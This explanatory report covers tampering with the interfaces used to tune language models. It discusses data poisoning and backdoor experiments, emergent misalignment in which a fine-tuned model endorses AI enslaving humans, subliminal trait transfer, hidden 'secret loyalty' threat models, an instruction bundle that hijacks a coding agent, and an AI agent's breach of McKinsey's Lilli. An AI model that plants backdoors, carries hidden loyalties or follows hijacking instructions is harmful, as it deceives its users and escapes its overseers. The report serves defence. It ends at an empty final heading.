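# Securing the interfaces used to tune AI models against malicious and accidental tampering

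## What a tuning interface is and what counts as tampering

A large language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time by running its input through billions of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. The model gets most of its knowledge from a first, very large round of training on text, but this round leaves open how the model should behave towards its users. Developers settle that afterwards by training the model further on smaller sets of examples, rewarding some kinds of answer over others, writing standing instructions for it and choosing the settings under which it runs. All of this is called tuning.

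A tuning interface is any dashboard, API (a way for one program to send requests to another), file, database or pipeline through which someone can change a model's behaviour after its main training. Some of these interfaces give access to the weights, and others to the configuration, which is everything else that shapes behaviour. The configuration consists of the system prompt (instructions a service's operator places before the user's messages), default settings, filters and routing, plus the data mix, reward function and hyperparameters while training runs.

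Anyone who can write to a tuning interface can change how the model treats all its users at once, often without touching program code. Software companies have much more experience reviewing code than reviewing a paragraph of English that steers a product with millions of users. Standards have started to address this. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, includes documenting prompts, along with data and models, as one of its thirteen principles.

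### From training to the user's screen

When a company trains a model and offers it to the public as a chat assistant, the training data is the earliest place where someone can set the model's behaviour. The company's data engineers choose and clean the data, contractors write sample answers, and customers may upload their own examples for fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Strangers contribute too, because developers collect text and code from the public web. A change in the data reaches users only when the company releases a model trained on it, which may take months for a flagship model and less than a day for a small fine-tuning job.

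The reward function comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a piece of code or a second model scores each attempt, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Research engineers write the scoring code, usually together with the practice task it scores. The engineer who launches the training run also sets its hyperparameters, the numbers that control the training, such as how far each step may move the weights. Like changes to data, changes to rewards and hyperparameters don't reach users until the next model.

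Training periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A release team picks one and the serving machines load it, so a swapped checkpoint can reach users within hours, and they may see no sign of it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that providers typically offer API endpoints with a fixed version name, which customers take as a promise of a consistent model, but that a provider can still change the model or the software behind that name.

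An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour as soon as a server loads the two together. The team that fits the model to a task or customer usually makes the adapter, but it can also come from outside. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, describe an attacker who publishes a doctored adapter on a sharing site for others to download, without ever touching anyone's training process. Their survey lists three further routes into fine-tuning: the training data, direct access to the weights, and a provider's fine-tuning service, where the attacker can only upload data and observe the outputs. Most of the research assumes an attacker who manipulates data, but this doesn't show how often real attackers do so.

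The remaining interfaces change a model's behavior without retraining it. Product staff write the system prompt, and an edit to it can take effect in the next conversation any user opens. Some assistants also read instructions from files on the user's computer, which puts a tuning interface outside the company. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) reports, for example, that the security firm Check Point found a bundle named Haiou that rewrites the trusted instructions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex so that the agent keeps inserting advertisements for an outside service.

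Default settings include how long the model reasons before it answers, how long the answer may be, and how randomly it chooses each word. These defaults matter because people tend to keep them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a 2026 account of changes to the company's coding tool, states that the product side chooses the default reasoning effort, which the tool sends to the model with each request. Users could pick another level, and the company added notices to remind them, but most kept the default. Intermediaries can also change these settings. A company that resells access to someone else's model can serve the model it advertises and still override the system prompt, the randomness or the length limit. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested 26 such overrides, ranging from a neutral prompt to a new persona, and found that the effect of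 each depended on both the override and the model.

Filters are separate programs, often small models, that inspect requests and answers and block some of them. Routing rules determine which model receives a request. Safety and infrastructure teams maintain both, and both can change within days of a launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a single model, is dated 9 June. A changelog that starts on 11 June records a revised safeguard that Anthropic says triggers a fallback to one of its Opus models. The routing can be quite noticeable to users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that a broad range of biology questions drops the user to the older Opus 4.8.

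The difference in speed matters for defence. The company has weeks to catch a bad change to data or rewards, but after training its effects are somewhere in billions of weights that nobody can read line by line. Anyone with access can read a bad system prompt in a minute and restore the old text almost as quickly, but by then the prompt has already been shaping answers to the public.

### The security vocabulary

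Security engineers aim to protect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these three properties to AI. Confidentiality means that sensitive information stays secret. The hidden instructions to WhatsApp's chatbot, including one not to mention privacy complaints, lost their confidentiality when they became public (Ofonagoro, 2026, *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints*). Integrity means that a model, its data and its configuration are free of unapproved changes. Rewriting the chatbot's prompt without approval would violate integrity, but reading it would not, because reading changes nothing. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker who floods the servers with requests until the assistant stops answering violates only availability.

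Tampering is primarily a failure of integrity, which Banerjee and Aarne judge gets too little attention from companies and governments. They judge that market incentives protect availability, since outages cost money, and that confidentiality is getting more attention.

Several tools protect a tuning interface. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. For example, an engineer who opens the prompt dashboard proves her identity with a password and a physical key. Authorisation determines whether the request is allowed, so the dashboard may let her edit a draft but not publish it. Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions needed for the task. A nightly job that copies settings into a usage report should be able to read those settings but not change them.

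A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. In the auditing scheme of *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider publishes a hash of its model when it deploys the model, which commits the provider to that model without revealing the weights. A hash alone doesn't show who approved the file, so an intruder who can replace both the file and the published hash can avoid detection. With a digital signature, the release manager signs the approved checkpoint with a secret key, and every server checks the signature before loading the file. An intruder without the key cannot produce a valid signature.

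An audit log records who changed what, and when. For hiring software under the European Union's AI Act, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that the entry for each modification include the old and new versions, the time the change took effect, the reason for it, the person who started it and the components it affected. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the prompts, the randomness settings and the safety layers in force, along with the names of those who may modify the system or roll it back to an earlier approved version. It sensibly does not require every low-level setting to be logged, but somebody then has to judge in advance which settings matter.

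### Tampering, and five ways a change can go wrong

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* lists three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. Such incidents look alike to an outsider, who sees only that the answers changed with the prompt, but they differ in what someone had approved.

Tampering is a change, deliberate or accidental, that departs from what the responsible body approved. The responsible body is whoever has the final say on a setting under the company's own rules, such as a release committee or a single product lead. Banerjee and Aarne's phrase "secret or unauthorized modifications" suggests an intruder, but the definition here also covers honest mistakes, because a model with the wrong reward function behaves the same way regardless of who put it there.

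The clearest case of tampering is a deliberate unapproved change, where someone knows a change needs approval and makes it anyway without getting it. For example, in a statement reproduced by the news site VentureBeat, xAI said that in May 2025 someone circumvented its review of prompt changes and directed its chatbot, Grok, to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or give a motive.

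A well-meant unapproved change is one that someone makes to help, without getting approval. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported an example from February 2025. According to xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, an employee who "thought [it] would help" had, without asking anyone, told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. This classification relies on the company's account. It is also debatable whether the change was unapproved, because Babuschkin also said, according to eWeek, that code reviewers had missed it, and a reviewer who looks at an edit and lets it through has arguably approved it.

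A developer can depart from its own policy by accident and not notice. Anthropic (2025) stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it did not train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. In a later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to that text in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the error had gone unnoticed through two earlier models.

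An approved harmful change passes the required review and does damage anyway. Anthropic spent several weeks testing an instruction to shorten Claude Code's answers, saw no decline in its evaluations, and shipped it. Four days later, it withdrew the instruction because it had hurt the quality of the code. This is not tampering, because everyone followed the rules and the fault was that the review could not detect the harm.

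Last, someone may use a permitted interface for a forbidden purpose. The logins and permissions are valid, but the use breaks the provider's terms. For example, a provider may let customers upload training data for fine-tuning, and a customer may upload data that weakens the model's refusals. The available example of a real incident involves a less formal interface, the public code repository, where anyone may publish. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text there which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 took in during training, after which users could bypass its safety guardrails. They cite an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the evidence comes from the person who claims the success. Misuse of this kind counts as tampering because the provider approved access only for certain purposes, and this was not one of them.

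### Two hard examples

Suppose the owner of an AI company orders an engineer to make the chatbot favour the owner's political views, which the company's written policy forbids. The order counts as approval only if the company's rules give the owner the final decision on prompts. If a review board has that authority, the edit is a deliberate unapproved change, even though the owner can dismiss anyone who refuses to make it. If the owner first had the policy changed through the proper procedure, the edit would be an approved change, even if it was harmful, and there would be a record of who had lifted the rule.

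Banerjee and Aarne's wording includes "secret" alongside "unauthorized", which matters because an owner with unlimited authority can still deceive users by making a change quietly. If tampering is defined only as a change made without approval, then a person who approves everything at a company can never tamper with its model. A real episode resembles this example, but only superficially. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in July that Grok had been given new instructions to assume bias in some media information, after Musk had criticised the chatbot's answers. The sequence alone establishes neither that he ordered the edit nor that any xAI policy forbade it.

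In the other example, nobody intends harm. A company's automated job rebuilds its chat service every night and installs the latest version of an outside software library. One night the library's maintainers raise the default randomness, and by morning the assistant gives more varied answers, though no employee has edited a setting. If the approved configuration stated a value for randomness and the new version ignored it, this is clearly an accidental departure. Probably more often, the configuration left the value blank and the library filled it in. The new value is then still better read as a departure, because the company approved the system it had tested, with the old value in force, though one could argue that it approved whatever the library supplied. If the company knowingly decided to accept such updates untested, the change is approved, but it may still be harmful.

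The practical solution is to set every important value explicitly and fix the version of every library. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends approval records for any change to the system prompt or to the settings that control word choice, and separate tracking of version changes in outside software. Version tracking would catch the nightly job, which would not appear in an approval log because nobody asked for approval. It would not show whether the maintainers had acted in good faith. If one of them had planted the new default on purpose, it would be a deliberate unapproved change, but the company's own records would look the same.

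### Which safeguard answers which case

| Kind of safeguard | Cases it answers | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and a second approver | Deliberate and well-meant unapproved changes | Harmful changes that the approvers accept; misuse by people with valid access; errors that no approver spots |
| Hashes and signatures | Unapproved changes to a file after approval, including accidental ones | Any fault already in the file when someone signed it |
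| Checks of a training run against its written specification | Accidental departures during training | A harmful specification; edits to prompts and settings after training |
| Testing, staged release and rollback | Approved harmful changes | Harm that the tests do not measure; edits that bypass the release process |
| Screening of customers' data and of the models they produce | Forbidden use of a permitted interface | Changes that the company's own staff make elsewhere |

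No row covers all five cases because every safeguard compares a change with something fixed beforehand, and some harmful changes match it. Permissions compare the person with a list of rights, and a customer who misuses a fine-tuning service is on that list. A signature check compares a file with the approved file, so a harmful change that was approved passes. Tests come closest to a general answer because they check behaviour regardless of who made the change, but they find only the problems somebody thought to test for, and they protect users only if the change has to go through them. Making one safeguard stricter therefore does little for the cases it does not detect. If a harmful prompt was approved, for example, requiring a longer password does not fix the problem.

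## How a changed setting turns into harm

How long a bad change does damage depends mostly on whether it gets into the model's weights. An edit to a system prompt leaves the weights unchanged. The serving software supplies the prompt again in each conversation, so the edit stops affecting new answers as soon as someone restores the old text.

Such an edit can still have a large effect. In a test reported in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers put eight examples of harmful financial or sports advice into a model's input without changing its weights. When the researchers presented the examples as demonstrations of how to answer, 32 to 34% of the scored answers were misaligned (roughly, harmful or malicious). When they presented the same advice as documents, in the same order, the figure was about 1%. A reviewer checking only for objectionable sentences would have found the same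 ones in both versions.

Restoring the prompt also doesn't correct the answers users have already received. If a coding assistant wrote insecure software over a weekend under a bad prompt, the software stays insecure until someone finds and fixes the flaws.

### Changes that training absorbs

Training changes a model's weights according to the reward function and dataset, and those changes remain after the reward code or data file is removed. Correcting the file protects the next run, but a model that has already been trained stays the same until the company retrains it or returns to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because an update had made the model too eager to flatter.

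### The reward sign error of 2019

An early accident shows how little it takes. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Paid labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then pushed GPT-2 towards continuations with a high value of

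R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the passage, y is a continuation and r is the reward model's score. The model in training gives y the probability π(y|x), while the original model gave it ρ(y|x). The logarithm is positive when the model has become more likely than the original to write y, so subtracting it penalises drift from the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

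The penalty exists because a reward model can give high scores to nonsense. In a trial with an automatic sentiment score and no penalty, GPT-2 continued a sentence about love with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". With the penalty, the best possible model writes y with probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r/β).

Take β = 1 and two continuations that the original model finds equally likely, a cheerful one scoring +1 and a grim one scoring −1. After ideal training, the model writes the cheerful one e² times as often, or about 7.4 times. If the sign of r alone is reversed, it writes the grim one 7.4 times as often. Gibberish that the original model found a million times less likely would need a score about 14 points higher to catch up, so it stays rare in both cases. Each combination of signs has its own result:

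| What training maximises | What the model moves towards |
|---|---|
| r − β · log(π/ρ) | Cheerful, natural text, as intended |
| r + β · log(π/ρ) | High scores, with a bonus for drift: incoherent text |
| −r + β · log(π/ρ) | Low scores, with a bonus for drift: incoherent text |
| −r − β · log(π/ρ) | The text that labellers liked least, written fluently |

Someone on the team reorganised the code and accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. They don't print the faulty formula, and their account fits only the last row. Probably the bug negated the whole of R, which turned the penalty into a bonus, and a second flip turned it back.

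The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. The reward model had therefore learned to give such text very low scores, which became the highest scores when the sign was reversed. GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, no matter how innocent the opening passage was.

The researchers were asleep during the run, so nobody stopped it, and they found the problem only when training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker halt the production line. Any labeller who saw the outputs could then have stopped the training. An automatic alarm that monitored only fluency or the quantity that training maximised would have missed the problem, because the text was fluent and that quantity would have risen as it does in a normal run.

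This was a research experiment with a new method, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors happen now. Reward code can still go wrong unnoticed, as when Anthropic accidentally exposed reasoning text to its reward code, but that error did not reverse the objective.

### How few bad documents are enough

A change to the data can be much harder to find than a wrong sign. Poisoning means planting harmful examples in training data, often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In earlier work, researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

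Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), using about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter at each size, and half or double that amount for some of the smaller models. They mixed each dataset with 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and ran every combination with three random seeds.

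The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, about one six-hundredth of the share that earlier work had assumed.

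The fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to tuning interfaces. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. For Llama, this held even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests, so it would have passed a routine check.

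The researchers did not test several steps of a real attack. They put the documents straight into the dataset, so the documents never had to get past a company's filters. They also did not show that a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives the safety training that follows, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and a more complicated one may need more examples. No one tested a model above 13 billion parameters, so the claim that 250 documents would be enough for a model of any size is an extrapolation.

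Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would have to plant 250,000 documents instead of 250. They stress that this would still be only about 0.0003% of the very large corpus in their example, but planting that many documents unnoticed is a much bigger operation. Their calculation also assumes that the 250-document result holds for a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained.

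### Narrow training with broad effects

Besides planting deliberate backdoors, fine-tuning can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, *Nature*, 2026; first released in February 2025). As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested a hired killer to a user tired of her husband, and claimed that AI should enslave humans.

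On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for some weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, such as for teaching. They conclude that the intention the examples seem to express matters as well as their content. Unlike a model with its refusals removed, the fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests. The researchers could also make the misbehaviour depend on a trigger, so that the model seemed normal when the trigger was absent.

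Other groups have reproduced the effect with datasets as different as bad medical advice and risky financial tips, but they disagree about its size and cause. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced it in a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. At first, training on 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid improvement disappeared once the researchers made the lengths similar. This suggests that a little more training may not be enough for a company to repair a model.

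Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment from fine-tuning spreads fairly predictably. They measured how far each test question was from the training data in the original model's internal representation. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same. Testers who know the fine-tuning data therefore have some idea which questions to try first.

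These rates need to be interpreted with caution. Another language model usually judges the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions. Its benchmark of eight models with public weights and thirteen datasets found large differences and no clear relation to model size, whereas Betley and colleagues had seen more misalignment in more capable models. Low rates are especially hard to interpret. *Position* (2026) reports that 4.5 to 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on odd but harmless preferences, such as unpopular tastes in art, which is about as high as some published rates for training on insecure code. A drop from 50% to 20% probably reflects a real difference, but a rate of 5% may be due as much to the test as to the model.

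Souly and colleagues' backdoors depended on the number of bad examples, almost regardless of how many clean ones surrounded them. Broad misalignment appears to depend more on the proportion of bad examples. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which it emerged only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. If that holds more widely, a few bad files in a large, mixed dataset are unlikely to make a model generally malicious. A small fine-tuning job on a single narrow subject is more at risk, and companies routinely run such jobs.

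### From one model to the next

Developers increasingly train new models on text written by existing models, so even a prompt edit can affect a new model's weights. Betley and colleagues used a system prompt to tell GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the 14,927 resulting lists. The new model gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had a format similar to the number lists. Fine-tuning on numbers produced without the instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, had almost no such effect.

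An attentive reader might have been suspicious of those lists, because they often contained numbers with ugly associations, such as 666. Banerjee and Aarne describe a less visible route, subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait writes data unrelated to that trait, and a model trained on the data picks up the trait anyway. This works only if both models come from the same base model, which is often the case at companies because they use one generation's outputs to tune closely related models. Restoring a prompt or retiring a faulty model therefore fully fixes the problem only if the model's outputs have not already entered a training set.

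### Reach, persistence and visibility

| What someone changes | Who is affected | How long it lasts | How easily others notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or default setting | Everyone whose conversations use it, at once | Until someone restores it; answers already given remain | The text is readable, but its effect may be hard to guess |
| Reward function | All users of the model trained with it | As long as that model is in use | Readable as code before training; afterwards only through behaviour |
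| Training data, to plant a backdoor | Users whose input contains the trigger | As long as the model is in use, though clean training may weaken it | A few documents among millions; ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger |
| Fine-tuning data on a narrow, harmful subject | All users, mainly on requests close to the data | As long as the model is in use; quick repairs are unreliable | Tests find it if they go beyond the narrow subject |
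| Outputs reused as training data | Users of later models | Possibly longer than the model that wrote them | The data may look harmless |

The system prompt is the obvious target for an attacker who wants to do harm quickly. Changing the training data is easier to hide, but it takes longer and its outcome is less certain. An attacker can also combine the two. Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights. The backdoor would then affect every conversation at once, and a reviewer who read the prompt might see only an odd phrase.

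### The case for deliberate, hidden modification

Most of the incidents so far in this account were accidents, experiments or clumsy edits. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a state or an insider could do something much worse with a widely used model, and their argument has five premises:

1. Many institutions will depend on a few models. Adoption is well documented. In a survey they cite, 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Neither figure shows how many decisions rest on any one model.
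2. Somebody will want to change such a model secretly. This is a forecast. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, reasoning from past sabotage of weapons programmes and industrial control systems.
3. The attacker can get the change in. An outsider can plant text on the public web, and an insider can alter the data used for tuning. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of poisoning in experiments. For a real product the evidence is thinner, and consists mainly of the self-reported DeepSeek episode.
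4. The developer will not notice. This is partly demonstrated. In one experiment they cite, a language model acting as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.
5. The altered model will serve the attacker's purpose in actual use. How far this has been shown depends on the purpose.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish four purposes for tampering with a model. Sabotage makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, and a developer can usually detect it with ordinary performance tests. They considered it unlikely given AI capabilities when they wrote. A systematic bias, for example in favour of a foreign government, is also fairly easy to detect by asking the model enough political questions. Correcting it is harder, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

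A coding model with a backdoor could write sound software for most customers but leave security holes when it recognises a government project. Laboratory work has shown that triggers of this general kind are feasible, but not that anyone has placed one in a government's coding tools.

The most serious possibility is a secret loyalty, in which a model pursues someone's interests in many situations, without a trigger, and hides that it does so. This is a forecast, since Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for it, though they expected that to change soon. Even with more capable models, an attacker would still have to work out how to instil such a precise loyalty, and Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether poisoning public data could ever do it.

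The main weakness of the argument is that nobody has demonstrated the whole chain in one deployed model. Text planted on the web has to survive filtering, be selected for training and persist through later safety training, and the attacker cannot check any of this. Results from one model also don't transfer reliably to another. When Li and colleagues repeated published fine-tuning attacks under uniform conditions for their survey, some that edited weights directly were much less effective on newer models, and one meant to carry a backdoor across languages failed completely on the small models they tested. The defences did not transfer well either, so these results offer defenders only limited reassurance.

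An attacker also has to balance usefulness against secrecy, because a backdoor that activates often gives the developer more chances to catch it, while one that activates rarely may achieve little. A state that has stolen an engineer's password may prefer to copy the weights or break into the target directly, since both give more certain results. Banerjee and Aarne use a similar argument to explain why they don't expect criminals to bother with such attacks. They argue that states could still find them worthwhile because of their scale. If most of a country's software comes from a handful of coding models, altering one model could give access to more systems than years of separate break-ins. The published experiments don't settle whether that scale makes up for the uncertainty, so it remains a matter of judgement.

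These objections are much weaker when the attacker is an insider. An engineer who works on tuning may know how the filters work, can add examples after them, and can see from the company's own tests whether the change worked. An executive may be able to override the controls altogether and has a plausible business reason for unusual access. Of the routes that Banerjee and Aarne describe, insider tampering requires the fewest unproven steps, and it depends mainly on how much one person can change alone.

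## Deciding who may change what

Access control limits how much one person, or an attacker with one stolen password, can change. After a tuning system authenticates the requester, it checks the request against a list of rules. Each rule combines a role, a resource, an action and a condition.

Suppose an engineer wants to change the refund policy in a shop assistant's system prompt. After she logs in to her staff account, the system looks up her role, a named set of permissions shared by everyone with the same job, which saves administrators from keeping a separate list for each employee. Her role is prompt editor, the resource is the shop assistant's prompt, and the action is editing it. The condition covers circumstances such as which computer she is using or whether a colleague has approved the edit. The system allows the request only if a rule gives her role that action on that resource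 and the condition is true at that moment. Otherwise, it refuses.

Refusing requests by default protects against oversights. If a central gateway rejects every request that no rule allows, and a developer forgets to add a rule for part of a service, nobody can use that part and a colleague soon reports it. When developers instead have to add a permission check to each part separately, forgetting one leaves that part open to anyone.

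### Reading, proposing, writing and deploying

A simple system distinguishes only between people who can view settings and people who can edit them. A tuning interface needs at least four separate actions. Someone who reads a prompt or dataset sees it but can't alter it. Someone who proposes a change submits it for others to consider, and nothing happens until they do. Writing alters a stored copy, and deploying makes a stored version the one that users get. A small team might divide them like this:

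| Role | May read | May propose | May write | May deploy | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt editor | Prompts and their test results | New prompt text | Drafts | Nothing | Login with a physical key |
| Fine-tuning operator | Approved datasets, results of own jobs | New datasets and hyperparameters | Candidate checkpoints in test storage | Nothing | Only on the training machines, for an approved job |
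| Release manager | Candidates, test results, live settings | Nothing | Nothing | Approved prompts and checkpoints, including earlier ones | A second person has approved that exact version |
| Nightly reporting job | Live settings | Nothing | Its own report | Nothing | From one machine, with a token that expires after 15 minutes |

The release manager can publish text, which is the most powerful permission in the table, so she cannot write any. Otherwise, she could publish her own text without anyone else seeing it first.

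A thief who steals the nightly job's credential can read the live settings and corrupt a usage report. With the prompt editor's credential, he can fill the drafts folder with bad prompts, but none reaches users unless reviewers accept it. With the release manager's credential, he can put only approved versions live, so the worst he can do is restore an old one with a known fault. A single administrator account shared by all four would be simpler to set up, but a thief who stole its credential from any of them could rewrite the prompt for every user.

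The fine-tuning operator's credential is more of a problem, because a thief could use it to train a checkpoint with a backdoor and leave it among the candidates. He couldn't release it himself, but ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor, so the release manager might choose it in good faith. Least privilege still helps, since the attack works only if someone else makes a mistake, but it doesn't prevent that mistake.

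Anyone who can edit the permissions can bypass these limits. An administrator who can give herself the release manager's role can deploy immediately. The permissions are therefore as sensitive as the prompts they protect, and very few people should be able to edit them.

### Expiry and isolation

If a thief steals a credential at a random moment, he can use it for half its lifetime on average. That is six months for a token that lasts a year and thirty minutes for one that lasts an hour. Employees won't log in every hour, so a central service usually keeps them logged in for longer and issues short-lived tokens in the background. For an automated job, it can issue a token when the job starts and cancel it when the job ends. Short lifetimes help much less if the thief still controls the computer that requests the tokens, because he can request another.

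When a provider tunes models for several customers, the rules must also stop one customer from reaching another's work. A common mistake is to check that a user has logged in but not that what she requests belongs to her. If she asks for fine-tuning job 4182, the program returns it even if it belongs to a competitor. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, says this fault is now called broken object-level authorisation. A safer program takes the customer's identity from the credential and searches only that customer's jobs. A provider can also give each customer separate storage, encryption keys and machines. This costs more, but it prevents one forgotten check from exposing every customer.

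### McKinsey's Lilli

Staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use its internal AI platform, Lilli, to search the firm's research and analyse documents. On 28 February 2026 an AI agent belonging to CodeWall, a security start-up, found a way into Lilli's database without a password. Nearly all the technical detail comes from CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March, which ends by inviting companies to try the start-up's automated attack testing. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, described himself as its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

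CodeWall says the agent found public documentation for more than 200 API endpoints, the addresses at which a service accepts requests from programs. Most required authentication, but 22 did not. One of the 22 saved users' searches to the database, and a flaw in how it did so let an outsider add commands. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) notes that this kind of flaw, called SQL injection, has been on record since the 1990s. CodeWall claims the agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours. Price told The Stack, a technology news site, that the AI usage had cost $20.

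CodeWall says 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts were accessible. It also reports a second fault, a missing ownership check like the one described above, that let the agent read individual employees' search histories. The agent also found 95 configurations for 12 types of model, which showed how McKinsey had instructed the models and what guardrails it had set.

Separately, CodeWall reports that Lilli's system prompts were in the database the agent could write to, so an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command. Later accounts, such as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, merge the two findings into "95 writable system prompts". In its own post, CodeWall gives 95 as the number of configurations exposed and does not say how many prompts were writable. It describes the testing as verification only and does not claim that the agent altered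 any prompt.

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey's head of security asked for the evidence, and the firm closed all the unauthenticated endpoints. In a statement on 11 March, McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed the problem within hours. It added that its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data. A person close to the firm told the Financial Times that McKinsey kept the files themselves in separate storage and that they were "never at risk". The statement doesn't mention the prompts, so McKinsey has not said publicly whether an outsider could have rewritten them.

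In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian considers the flaw credible but its scale unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or sample commands, and its figures could count either the records that the agent could have reached or those it actually retrieved. If they count reachable records, McKinsey's statement and CodeWall's numbers can both be true. The same caution applies to the prompts, since CodeWall published no demonstration of write access. However, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey could have objected to anything plainly false.

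If CodeWall is right, the database account's permissions were a problem as well as the missing logins. A function that records searches only needs permission to add rows to one table, but this one used an account that could write to everything, including the prompts. Because Lilli apparently read its prompts straight from that database, anyone who could write a prompt could also deploy it. Limiting the account to what the function needed would have protected the prompts, though the search records would still have been exposed. Promptfoo similarly argues that the way in was ordinary, and that the AI platform only increased how much an intruder could affect.

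### Would a rewritten prompt leave a trace?

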